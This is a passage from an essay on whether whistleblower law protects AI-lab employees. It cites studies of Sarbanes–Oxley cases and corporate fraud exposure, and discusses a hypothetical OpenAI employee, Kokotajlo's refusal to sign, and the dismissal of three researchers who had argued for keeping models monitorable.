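Even a law that covers the right people may not help them much. Richard Moberly studied the first three years of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which protects whistleblowers at listed American companies and divides the burden of proof in the same favourable way. Employees won 3.6% of their cases at the first stage and 6.5% of their appeals. Many lost because officials decided that the law did not cover them or their complaint, before considering why the company had dismissed them. Some of the cases were presumably weak, but SB 53's narrow definitions would also let a company's lawyers argue that the law does not cover an employee or a complaint.

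Being right does not reliably protect people either. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) examined more than 200 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies. Of the employees who had exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said they were later fired, pushed into resigning, or given significantly different duties. Most of these employees had warned of a real problem. The sample leaves out employees who quietly persuaded their managers, so it exaggerates the danger of speaking up in general.

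Legal protection affects what an employee loses by speaking, but it can do little about respect, which is more a matter of whether anyone listens. If OpenAI had to take Mara back after an unlawful dismissal, she would have her desk and her salary, but her manager might avoid being alone with her. He might also stop criticising her work for fear of another lawsuit, so she would learn less from him. Her colleagues could obey the law and still regard her as a bad colleague.

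Protection from retaliation can also make an individual warning less persuasive. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign convinced people he was sincere because it could have cost him nearly $2 million, a risk people don't take to express a mild doubt. If speaking up carries no risk, more people will do it, including some who are only slightly worried, and managers will have to judge each concern by its evidence instead of by the speaker's sacrifice. A company should still prefer this, because it would otherwise hear only from people who can afford to lose their jobs or are certain enough to risk them.

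Researchers can also have their leaders' respect and still lose their jobs. OpenAI's research leaders wrote that they had championed the three researchers' voices and placed enormous trust in them. The leaders agreed that the industry had to keep its models monitorable, as the researchers had argued for months, but stood by the decision to dismiss the three.
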